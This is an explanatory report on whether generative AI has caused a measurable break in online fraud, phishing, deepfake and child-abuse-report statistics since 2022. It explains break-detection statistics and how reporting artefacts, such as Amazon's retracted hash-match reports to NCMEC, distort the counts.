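# Has AI Caused a Step Change in Online Abuse? Statistical Tests and the Evidence Since 2022

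## The question, the kinds of abuse and the dates that matter

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It came into wide public use in 2022, and since then police forces, security companies and journalists have blamed it for surges in spam, phishing, fraud, political manipulation and fake sexual imagery. All of these problems existed before generative AI, and several were already growing fast.

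American crime figures show how hard it is to tell whether AI caused a rise in online abuse. Losses reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the FBI collects complaints about online crime, rose 26% in 2025 to $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). AI tools improved a great deal in the same year, but losses had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. The latest rise may be due to AI or to older causes, such as the cryptocurrency investment scams that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run with forced labour.

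The question has two parts: whether online abuse departed from its earlier trend at some point after 2022, and if so, whether generative AI was the reason. A departure can take two forms. A step change, or level shift, is a sudden, lasting move of a series above or below its earlier trend. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast the series grows, with or without a sudden jump. Growth that the earlier trend and its normal variation already predict is trend continuation, even if the total is alarming.

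### Five kinds of abuse

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise; ChatGPT runs on one. A deepfake is AI-generated audio or imagery of people saying or doing things they never said or did, or of events that never happened. Both definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

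Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, much of it advertising. It need not involve theft, and it is profitable even if very few recipients respond. In phishing, an offender poses as somebody the victim trusts, by email, text message or fake website, to get passwords and other confidential details. Business email compromise is similar but more targeted. The offender takes over or imitates an account that a company trusts, often an executive's or a supplier's, and gets an employee to send money.

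Fraud is the wider category of deception for gain, and online it includes fake investments, fake romances and fake technical support. It overlaps with phishing because phishing messages are often the first step in a fraud. The FBI gives every complaint exactly one crime type and groups business email compromise with fraud, separately from phishing, so the same incident could be counted under different types depending on how an analyst reads it.

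Influence operations are coordinated campaigns to shift what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind them. Governments run some of them and hire private firms to run others. Non-consensual sexual imagery means sexual photos or videos of a person made or shared without their consent. These include both leaked real photographs and fakes, and generative AI mainly affects the fakes.

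### Four things AI could change

"AI has made phishing worse" can mean at least four things. Offenders may make more attempts. The AI share, meaning the fraction of abusive items made with generative AI, may rise. Attempts may succeed more often or do more damage. Or people who previously lacked the necessary language, programming or image-editing skills may start to take part.

These can move separately. Suppose a gang sends a million phishing emails a month and switches from copied templates to a language model. The AI share of its mail goes from zero to 100%, but the total stays at a million. If spam filters catch the new emails as well as the old ones, the number of victims doesn't change either. Conversely, a handful of calls to finance departments in a cloned voice could add a lot to losses without showing up in any count of attempts.

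The AI share is the easiest of the four to misread, because it started near zero and was almost certain to rise. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) addresses this by treating AI-enabled investment fraud as a subset of all investment fraud. About 4,400 of the investment complaints made to the FBI in 2025, or roughly 6%, mentioned AI. That figure could be too low or too high as a measure of AI use, because many victims cannot tell whether AI wrote to them, and some complaints may mention AI only because the fake investment was in an AI company.

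*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split for cyberattacks. It calculates expected harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does, first without AI and then with it. The calculation rightly leaves out the AI share, since a victim loses the same money whatever wrote the email. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected harm, and no single factor accounted for the increase across scenarios. These results are based on estimates by cybersecurity experts and by language models standing in for experts, not on counts of real attacks. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the numbers of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability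 cannot exceed one. Yet they disagreed most about things that a good time series could count.

A bottleneck elsewhere can also limit the effect of a gain in one factor. Bengio and colleagues point out that in influence operations, getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. If so, a tool that makes writing nearly free will not increase reach much.

### The candidate dates

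A before-and-after comparison needs a date, and there are several to choose from.

- August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, modify and run on a home computer. Other open image models follow.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which puts a capable language model in front of anyone with a browser.
- From 2023: voice cloning becomes cheap. In January 2024 fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, a case that *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns with AI-generated voices of senior US officials, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).
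- 2024 and 2025: video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3 appear.
- 2025 and 2026: coding agents spread. These are language models that software runs in a loop, so that they read and change the files of a program with little supervision.
- Early 2026: users of Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, produce sexualised images of real people without their consent.

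None of these dates marks a clear break. The first two are only three months apart, so their effects are hard to separate in annual data, and language models and face-swapping tools were in use before either. More importantly, a launch date marks when a tool became available, and offenders may take it up much later. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, liken cybercriminals to small technology start-ups, which adopt new tools slowly and piecemeal and need time to adapt them to local conditions. They draw on an earlier model in which a criminal use of technology has to get past barriers to entry, find a way to scale and clear bottlenecks before it saturates.

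Slow adoption of this kind tends to produce a gradual change in the trend rather than a sudden jump. If 3% of phishing gangs started using a language model each month, and each then sent 50% more emails, total volume would grow every month by 1.5% of its original level. No single month would look unusual, but after two years the total would be about a third higher than it would have been otherwise. A test only for a sudden jump in December 2022 would not detect this increase.

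Jumps are more plausible where a tool needs no adaptation. Hughes and colleagues separate harms that require skilled repurposing of a tool from harms that a public product enables "out of the box", and they give Grok as an example of the second. A step change is therefore more likely to appear after an access shock, a sudden change in how easily people can use a tool, than during the gradual spread of chatbots among people who already had methods that worked.

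### Reading a series

A few statistical ideas are needed to go further. Take an imaginary national reporting centre that counts phishing complaints every month.

The trend is the path the count follows, ignoring month-to-month variation. The shape one expects it to have affects whether a break appears. If complaints double every year, each year adds more than the last, so someone who expects a straight line will see a break every year, while someone who expects constant percentage growth will see none.

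The counterfactual is what the series would have done without the event in question, here the arrival of generative AI. Nobody can observe it, so analysts usually estimate it by extending the earlier trend past the date of the event. This estimate can mislead in both directions. If banks and email providers strengthened their defences after 2022, complaints might have fallen without AI, so a count that stayed on trend could hide a real AI effect. A boom in cryptocurrency could also push the count off trend even if AI had no effect.

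A confidence interval is the range of values that the data support reasonably well. Analysts usually compute it so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times. An estimated jump of 10% with an interval from minus 5% to plus 25% is compatible with both no jump and a large one, so it does not prove that nothing happened. Short series give wide intervals, and as of December 2026 annual statistics cover only three complete years after the launch of ChatGPT.

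Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring observations to be alike. A scam campaign that raises complaints in March is probably still running in April, so two high months are not two independent pieces of evidence. Ordinary formulas treat them as independent, which makes intervals too narrow and leads to false findings of a break.

A control series is a comparable series that the event should not have affected. Suppose the reporting centre introduces a simpler web form. Complaints about physically stolen bank cards should then rise along with complaints about phishing, and comparing the two helps remove the form's effect. It is hard to find aוcomparable series that AI has not affected, and it gets harder as more offenders use AI for more things.

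### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

Even a well-measured total does not show how much of the harm AI has added. Marginal risk is the harm a technology makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it in models that anyone can download. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without these models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

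Kapoor and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk from open image models considerable for faked sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, but open models let non-experts make pictures of a specific person on an ordinary computer, and defences were weak. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers and defenders alike already had automated tools. Such estimates apply only to the tools available at the time, and the second now looks out of date. Two years later Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminal groups were actively using general-purpose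 AI in their operations.

The answer also depends on the starting point. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Measured against the second baseline, every new model can seem to add only a little danger while the total keeps growing. Trend analysis can have the same problem. An analyst who re-estimates the "normal" trend each year, with the latest year included, gradually counts any AI effect as normal. The baseline without modern AI is therefore the right one for measuring what has changed since 2022. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes this approach to cyberattacks and biological weapons, modelling the harm expected without AI separately from the harm that AI adds.

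The answer affects which remedies make sense. If abuse is continuing on its earlier trend, the case is strongest for expanding what already works, such as better filters, faster takedowns and quicker action by banks. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* reports that in 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the more than $1.1 billion in attempted thefts it acted on. Freezing a transfer protects the victim whether or not AI wrote the scam message. A break from the earlier trend may call for new measures, such as limits on what image generators will produce or a requirement to label synthetic media. Governments also have to decide before the evidence is complete, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed.

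Restricting AI models would help more where AI has enabled people who had no other way to do the harm. Where offenders have switched to AI from other tools and the total amount of abuse has not changed, they would mostly go back to their templates if the models were restricted, even if AI's share of the abuse is high.

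## How a step change is defined and detected

If the imaginary reporting centre's monthly count has been rising by 10 complaints a month, a level shift might put it 150 above that path at once, after which it would keep rising by 10 a month. A slope change, say from 10 to 15 a month, is hard to see at first, but the gap between the count and its old path widens every month. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical technology trends by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of book production in Western Europe, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press was invented.

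A temporary spike looks like a level shift until it ends. After the pandemic, offline crime in Northern Ireland returned to its earlier level while cybercrime remained high, according to *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high*. In the first months, nobody could have known which change would last. Formal tests can also give the wrong answer. In simulations for *Is there a trend break in US GNP*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, wars and depressions had large but temporary effects on output, yet a widely used test was highly likely to classify them as breaks in the trend. Lockdowns cause the same problem in studies of online abuse because they came shortly before the new AI tools. An analyst can add a variable that equals one only in the lockdown months, which keeps those months from distorting the estimated trend.

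A change can also follow an S-curve, the usual path of a new tool's adoption, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last users join. Suppose the share of phishing gangs with a language model runs 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% over eight years, and each gang that adopts one sends 50% more email. Total volume is then 6% above its old path in the third year, 25% in the fifth and 48% in the eighth. Hardly anyone would notice the change in the third year. In the fifth, it could be mistaken for a permanent rise in the growth rate. Growth returns to its old rate once nearly every gang has adopted a model, leaving a level shift that took most of a decade.

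### The segmented regression

The standard way to measure a jump and a slope change together is an interrupted time series analysis. The analyst picks the date of the event in advance and fits this regression to the whole series:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·time since the event + error

Y is the count in a given month, and "time" numbers the months from the start of the data. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from the event onwards. "Time since the event" is 0 until the event and then counts upwards. The coefficients have these meanings:

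- b0 is the level at the start of the series.
- b1 is the monthly gain before the event.
- b2 is the jump at the event, the level shift.
- b3 is the change in the monthly gain, so that the gain after the event is b1 + b3.

The error is whatever the two lines leave unexplained. The counterfactual is the first line, b0 + b1·time, continued past the event.

If b0 = 1,000, b1 = 10, b2 = 150 and b3 = 5, and the event is in month 24, the old trend would have given 1,360 complaints a year later, in month 36. The regression gives 1,360 + 150 + 5 × 12 = 1,570, so the estimated effect is 210 complaints and growing by 5 a month. Because the estimate changes over time, anyone who quotes a single effect from such a regression has to specify the month it applies to.

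If the analyst enters the month number instead of "time since the event" in the last variable, the fitted lines stay the same, but b2 becomes the gap between them at month zero, two years before the event. In this example, b2 would be 30 instead of 150. *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) uses the correct form, with the release of ChatGPT as the event.

The regression can only model a sudden jump and a change from one straight line to another. If the data follow a slow S-curve, it will split the rise between b2 and b3, and the split will depend mostly on where the data end.

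### Straight lines and constant percentages

The series 100, 140, 196, 274 grows by a steady 40% a year, so its yearly gains rise from 40 to 56 to 78. A straight line fitted to the first three years forecasts 241 for the fourth, and the actual figure is about 14% higher. An analyst who expected linear growth, and who knew that a chatbot had come out at the end of the third year, would mistake this compound growth for a step change.

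Taking logarithms removes the illusion, because constant percentage growth becomes a straight line on a log scale. The natural logarithms of the four numbers are 4.61, 4.94, 5.28 and 5.61, rising by about 0.34 each time. The segmented regression then works as intended, and its coefficients describe proportional changes. A b2 of 0.10 means a jump of about 10.5%, because e^0.10 ≈ 1.105, and a b2 of 0.69 means a doubling.

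Log scales can also mislead. A series that gains 40 a year (100, 140, 180, 220) grows by 40%, then 29%, then 22%, so it appears to slow down on a log scale, which could mask a real acceleration. Analysts should use the earlier data to choose between the scales if there are enough of them. Often there are not, so it is sensible to run the test on both scales. A break that appears on only one may be due more to the choice of curve than to the event. Zero has no logarithm, so rare offences such as voice-clone fraud, which have months with no incidents, need a regression designed for small counts.

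### Size in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it is ahead of the old trend. It divides the jump by the previous yearly gain, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's own example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. It now stands at 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of more than 10 years "substantial" and one of more than 100 years "large".

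Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate is easy to understand, and it allows comparisons between things as different as bridges and explosives. The measure is misleading when the earlier trend is nearly flat, because the jump is then divided by a yearly gain close to zero. For example, if complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,003 over three years and then reach 1,020 the next year, the last gain is 17 times the usual one, so a rise of 1.7% counts as a 16-year discontinuity. If a series that grows 40% a year suddenly doubles relative to its trend, the jump is only about two years of progress on a log scale (0.693 ÷ 0.336), although it matters far more to victims than the 1.7% rise.

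The historical cases show the same sensitivity. The Eiffel Tower was a discontinuity of roughly 10,000 years relative to the tallest structures ever built, a record that had barely risen since the pyramids, but only 54 years relative to the tallest structures then standing. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that this figure falls to between 11 and 13 years if one fits the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

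AI Impacts partly deals with this by judging separately whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. AI Impacts (2019), a description of the method, adds that a departure should surprise us less where the earlier data are sparse or erratic. That is sound, but the judgement is made by eye, and the size in years makes no allowance for random variation. The investigation also looked specifically for trends with jumps, so we cannot infer from its 20 substantial cases among 38 trends how common jumps are in general. For online abuse, its most useful finding may be a negative result which suggests that a powerful new tool need not cause a jump in a social statistic. Penicillin cured syphilis, yet American deaths from the disease show no discontinuity of more than ten years.

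### Testing a date chosen in advance

Even without a break, two lines will always fit a series at least as well as one. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The analyst fits one line to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, then fits separate lines before and after the event and adds up theirs. The test statistic is

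F = [(S1 − S2) / k] ÷ [S2 / (n − m)]

where S1 is the sum of squared errors with one line, S2 the sum with two, k the number of coefficients that may change, n the number of observations and m the number of coefficients in the two-line version. Suppose 48 monthly values on a log scale give S1 = 0.60 and S2 = 0.50. With a level and a slope that may both change, k is 2 and m is 4, so F = (0.10 ÷ 2) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 44) = 4.4. If there were no break and the errors were independent, F would exceed 3.2 only 5% of the time. The test therefore reports a break. It is the same as asking whether b2 and b3 in the segmented regression are both zero.

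All this assumes the analyst chose the date without looking at the outcome. Hansen (1992) explains why even a famous event may not meet that condition. Economists consider the 1974 oil shock important because they saw output slow after it, so a test for a break in 1974 uses the same data twice. ChatGPT's launch date is better in one respect, since OpenAI picked it for reasons unrelated to crime figures. But an analyst who can also try dates for Stable Diffusion, cheap voice cloning, video generators, coding agents and Grok has six chances of a false alarm. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95^6). Tests on the same series are not independent, so the actual figure is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

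Choosing the break date after looking at the graph makes a false positive much more likely. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) generated 1,000 artificial histories of American output from a model with a steady trend and no break, then compared the largest F statistic in each history with the usual 5% threshold. The test wrongly detected a break in 98% of them. Some of that excess came from applying textbook thresholds to a fairly short, autocorrelated series, but the rate was still 65% with thresholds corrected for this. Limiting the search to a six-year window reduced it only to about 20%.

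Christiano found that when the break date is chosen by searching for the largest F statistic, the threshold for significance rises from the textbook value of 3.1 to 10.2. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for early 1950. According to conventional tables, the probability of a value that large without a break is well under 1%, but it was more than 40% after Christiano accounted for the search.

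Someone who sees a fraud series turn upwards in spring 2023 and then finds an AI release from around that time has searched for a break date without recording the search. AI companies release products so often that some launch will always be close to the upturn. One safeguard is to publish the suspected break date before seeing the data. Another is to repeat the test at placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, and count how often it detects a break.

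### Searching for an unknown date

An open search for the break date is legitimate if the threshold accounts for it. The sup-F test computes the Chow statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest value ("sup" is short for supremum, the upper limit of a set). Statisticians had the idea by 1960 but could not work out how large that value should be when there is no break. Ordinary theory did not apply because the break date exists only if the hypothesis under test, that there is no break, is false. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the value's distribution for a wide class of models.

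In practice the steps are as follows.

1. Leave out the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the two lines would rest on too few points.
2. Compute the Chow statistic at each remaining date.
3. Compare the largest value with Andrews's thresholds.
4. If it passes, take as the break date the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors.

When two coefficients may change, Andrews's 2003 correction to the published tables gives a 5% threshold of 11.72 if the analyst searches for the break date, compared with 5.99 if the date is fixed in advance. These thresholds are for a related statistic about twice as large as F, so they correspond to F values of roughly 5.9 and 3.0. The F of 4.4 in the example above therefore counts as a break only if the analyst named the date beforehand. Andrews's thresholds do not apply to a regression on time, because the theory requires explanatory variables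 that do not trend. Simulated thresholds such as Christiano's, which are higher still, are a better guide for such a regression.

Short series can also make these tests unreliable. In his lectures *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests for a break in an equation for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The standard tables gave a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a statistic at least that large would occur 0.8% of the time if there were no break. A simulation fitted to the actual data gave 0.106, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Hansen had about 200 observations, and nearly all series on AI-related abuse have fewer.

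Even when a test finds a strong break, its date may remain uncertain. Hansen's tests found strong evidence that the volatility of GDP fell in the early 1980s. One method dated the break to between the second and fourth quarters of 1983, while a more cautious one gave a range from late 1980 to late 1993. An estimated break "in late 2022" could easily be just as imprecise, in which case it could not distinguish the effect of ChatGPT from that of Stable Diffusion, or either from the end of the pandemic.

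Leaving out the ends of the series also means that the search misses recent changes. In ten years of monthly data up to November 2026, the last 15% is 18 months, so the search excludes the Grok episode of early 2026. For recent changes, Hansen describes a separate test, also by Andrews, that compares the errors in the last few months with those in every earlier stretch of the same length.

Many abuse series probably have more than one break, for instance one in 2020 from the pandemic and another later. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed two methods for finding multiple breaks. The joint method compares every combination of break dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, using an algorithm that keeps the computation manageable. The sequential method finds one break, splits the series there, tests each part and repeats until no part shows another. Both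 methods need a rule for when to stop, because each extra break improves the fit. EViews' *User's Guide*, the manual of a statistics program, lists both sequential tests and information criteria, which are scores that penalise every added break. In a study of AI's effect, these methods can give the pandemic its own break and test the later period separately. They need a long series, though, because each segment must have enough data to estimate its own trend.

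The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test forecasts each month from the months before it and adds up the forecast errors. In a stable series, the positive and negative errors roughly cancel and the total wanders around zero. After a shift, the errors mostly share a sign and the total drifts away from zero. Suppose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale and begin to average +0.05, too little to notice in any single month. After 24 months they add up to about 1.2, whereas chance alone would typically produce a total of about 0.5 in either direction. This makes CUSUM useful for monitoring a series as new figures come in. Its main limitation, according to Hansen's 1992 paper, is that it essentially detects changes in the level and can miss changes in other coefficients.

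### Errors that resemble their neighbours

Every threshold so far becomes too lenient if the errors are autocorrelated. The usual simple model is

error this month = r × error last month + fresh noise

where r lies between −1 and 1. With r = 0.6, 48 months carry about as much information on the average level as 12 independent months would.

Several methods account for autocorrelation. Newey–West standard errors keep the ordinary estimates and widen the intervals. The Prais–Winsten method estimates r, subtracts the predictable part of each error and fits the regression again. Restricted maximum likelihood estimates r while allowing for the information already used to fit the trend lines, and ARIMA models include the dependence in the regression from the start. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) compared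 such methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points, with 10,000 data sets for each of 800 scenarios. All of them estimated the jump and the slope change correctly on average, but they underestimated the autocorrelation in short series, so their 95% intervals usually contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

Turner and colleagues recommend restricted maximum likelihood for series of 12 points or more. For shorter series they prefer ordinary regression, because there are too few points to estimate the autocorrelation and a bad correction does more harm than no correction. They also warn against testing for autocorrelation first and correcting only if the test finds it. In simulations with 48 points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the popular Durbin–Watson test detected it only 7% of the time.

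The choice of statistical method can determine whether a study finds a step change. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital's switch to cleaning rooms with bleach, using 10 months of infection data from before the change and 24 from after. The estimated drop in infections was similar under every method, between 0.37 and 0.44 per 1,000 patient days, but the p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, on both sides of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

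Estimates of jumps seem to depend more on how the errors are modelled than estimates of slope changes do. *Nursing workforce trends in Kazakhstan, 2003–2024* analyses yearly data, which is what most fraud statistics provide. When its model of the errors changed, the estimated jump shrank by about a third while the slope change hardly moved, and the paper's advice is not to read the jump as a real effect. A claimed step in annual abuse figures deserves the same suspicion until it holds up under more than one model of the errors.

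### Forecasting the counterfactual

A segmented regression continues the old trend as a rigid straight line. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a more flexible forecast at Google, originally to measure the effect of advertising. It builds the series from parts that can change over time:

- count = level + seasonal pattern + b × control series + noise
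- next level = level + slope + noise
- next slope = slope + noise

The model is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from stated assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. The analyst fits it only to the period before the event, then simulates thousands of possible continuations using the control series' actual values after the event. Subtracting each simulation from the observed count gives a distribution of possible effects for each month, and adding up the months gives the total effect with an interval around it. If there are many candidate controls, the model starts from the assumption that most are irrelevant and averages over different selections, so the analyst does not have to choose a single set.

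The forecast depends heavily on the control series, so the shortage of series unaffected by AI is a serious limitation here. If AI also raised a control series, the forecast would rise with it and the estimated effect would be too small.

Forecasts also become less certain the further ahead they run. A slope that can drift a little each month can drift a long way in three years, and Brodersen and colleagues note that such forecasts often have implausibly wide intervals at long range. (They offer a variant in which the slope tends to return to a long-run average.) The method works best soon after a sharp event, such as an access shock. *Triggered* (2026), a study of how outside events affect extremist groups, forecast just one week ahead, using the 11 weeks before each event along with other series. A gradual effect of chatbots over several years would be hard to detect, because most of it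 would fall where the intervals are very wide.

### How large a change the data could reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. For short series it can be startlingly low. Take five yearly figures on a log scale with independent errors, and suppose the estimated residual deviation, the typical distance from the trend line, is 0.10, or about 10%. The 95% prediction band for the sixth year extends above the trend by

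0.10 × 1.449 × 3.182 = 0.461

The 1.449 is the square root of 1 + 1/5 + 9/10. The 1 accounts for noise in the new year, the 1/5 for uncertainty about the level of the line, and the 9/10 for uncertainty about its slope, which grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data. The 3.182 comes from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is the five data points minus the two coefficients of the line. It would be 1.96 if the residual deviation were known exactly. Since e^0.461 = 1.59, the next year must be about 59% above trend to rise above the band.

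With 48 monthly points and the same deviation, the two multipliers fall to 1.042 and 2.013, and a single month needs to be only about 23% above trend to be significant. A lasting jump is easier to detect because many months provide evidence of it. In the segmented regression, with 24 months before a fixed date and 24 after, an estimated jump of about 12% is significant.

Even these figures overstate the tests' sensitivity, because if the true rise equals the threshold, random noise will push the observed rise below it almost half the time. The last column of the table gives the rise needed for an 80% chance of detection when the true deviation is 0.10.

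| Data | Observed rise needed for significance | True rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly points, one new year | 59% | about 85% |
| 48 monthly points, one new month | 23% | about 35% |
| 24 months before and 24 after, lasting jump | 12% | about 18% |

Monthly figures are usually noisier than yearly ones, and autocorrelation would raise the thresholds further. Small effects are hard to detect even with more data. In simulations with a year of daily data before the event and six months after it, Brodersen and colleagues missed a 1% increase about 90% of the time, though they usually detected a 25% increase.

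When a series has few data points, failing to find a break is weak evidence that none occurred. Even if AI had raised a type of fraud by 40% in one year, an analyst with five earlier annual figures would probably have reported that the series was on trend.

Anyone who wants to argue for continuity needs a test that can fail to support it. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The analyst first states the smallest change that would matter, say a jump of 20%, which is 0.182 on the log scale. The starting assumption is that the true change is at least that large, upwards or downwards, and the data have to rule out both. In practice this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.182 and +0.182. (The level is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

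Suppose the 48-month regression estimates a jump of 3%, with a 90% interval from about −7% to +13%. The interval lies inside the 20% margin, so the data support the claim that no jump as large as 20% occurred. A trend fitted to five yearly points cannot support that claim, whatever the value of the sixth point. Even if the sixth point fell exactly on the trend line, the interval would extend to 41% above the line.

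Analysts have to set the margin before they see the results, because a wide enough margin makes any series look continuous. They also need a margin for the change in slope. Extra growth of 1% a month puts a series 27% above its old path after two years, which is a larger gap than a one-time jump of 20% would leave.

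## How changes in reporting create or hide a step

All of these tests take the count as given. But a hotline or a police force can count only records, and a record exists only if somebody noticed the abuse, somebody reported it, and a clerk or a program filed it under the right heading:

recorded count = events × chance of detection × chance of reporting × chance of classification + false records

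False records are duplicates, reports of things that did not happen, and reports filed under the wrong heading. A reporting artefact is a change in the count caused by changes in who reports, what is included or how hard people look.

Suppose 10,000 scams occur in a country each month. Victims recognise 40% of them as scams and report half of those, and the reporting centre files 60% of the reports as online fraud. If it files no false reports, the centre records 1,200 cases a month.

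| What changes | Calculation | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 | 1,200 |
| Scams increase by half | 15,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 | 1,800 |
| Bank warnings help victims recognise scams | 10,000 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 | 1,800 |
| A simpler form encourages reporting | 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.60 | 1,800 |
| The centre broadens its fraud category | 10,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 | 1,800 |
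| Scams increase by half but become harder to recognise | 15,000 × 0.27 × 0.50 × 0.60 | about 1,200 |

A rise in abuse and a simpler reporting form can each increase the number of reports by 50%. In a segmented regression on the log scale, either would produce an estimated step of b2 = 0.405. A longer series would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't show which of the two had changed. Small changes in how abuse is recorded also compound. If the rates of detection, reporting and classification each rise by a fifth, the count rises by 73%, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

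American figures on child sex trafficking contain a very large step of this kind. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from online companies and the public. Reporting trafficking was voluntary for companies until May 2024, when the REPORT Act made it compulsory. Their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, Shehan (2026) told the US Senate on NCMEC's behalf that the rise was a direct result of the law and that the new figure is closer to the true scale of the problem. Any break test would find this step, but interpreting it requires knowing about the law.

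### Generative AI in the CyberTipline

NCMEC began tracking reports linked to generative AI in January 2023. That October, it added an option to its form to mark a file as AI-generated. An earlier version of NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* gave yearly totals of 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 14-fold rise followed by a 22-fold rise.

In July 2025, the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in six months. The article, which also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), said that Amazon had filed 380,000 of the reports, OpenAI 75,000, and Stability AI fewer than 30. This suggests that the count depended more on who was searching than on where the images came from, since no company sees what people make with Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

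Other outlets repeated the figure as a count of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025). The Times printed a correction the next day, which Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes. The Times now said that the 485,000 also included attempts to create such material, but this was still wrong for Amazon's share of the figure.

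Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, had reason to doubt the figure. Pfefferkorn and colleagues had interviewed technology companies and NCMEC for an earlier study and learned that companies ticked the form's single "Generative AI" box for very different reasons. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that a tick could mean a new AI-made image, a written request for one, an old photograph a user had uploaded with a prompt, or an old photograph in a model's training data. No public information showed which of these Amazon meant.

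A January 2026 Bloomberg article, which also ran in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), reported that Amazon had been scanning the data it collects for training AI models. Software compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with those of known abuse images of real victims, and Amazon reported every match. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. From this, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated imagery.

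Most of Amazon's matches were not abuse material. The company had set its matching threshold loosely to avoid missing anything, and later had people check the results. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 reports that year, of which 4,376 were confirmed abuse material. It retracted the other 1,093,671. According to Amazon's transparency report for 2025, the scan covered billions of items, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand or less was enough to produce more than a million false records.

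The 2024 figure probably has the same fault. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. If all of them carried the AI label, they made up 46% of the 67,000. Amazon opened this separate channel during 2024, according to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* (2026). The campaign group Fight the New Drug (2025) cites an NCMEC figure of fewer than 7,000 AI-related reports for the first half of 2024, so about 60,000 arrived in the second half. Amazon's new channel could account for up to half of those.

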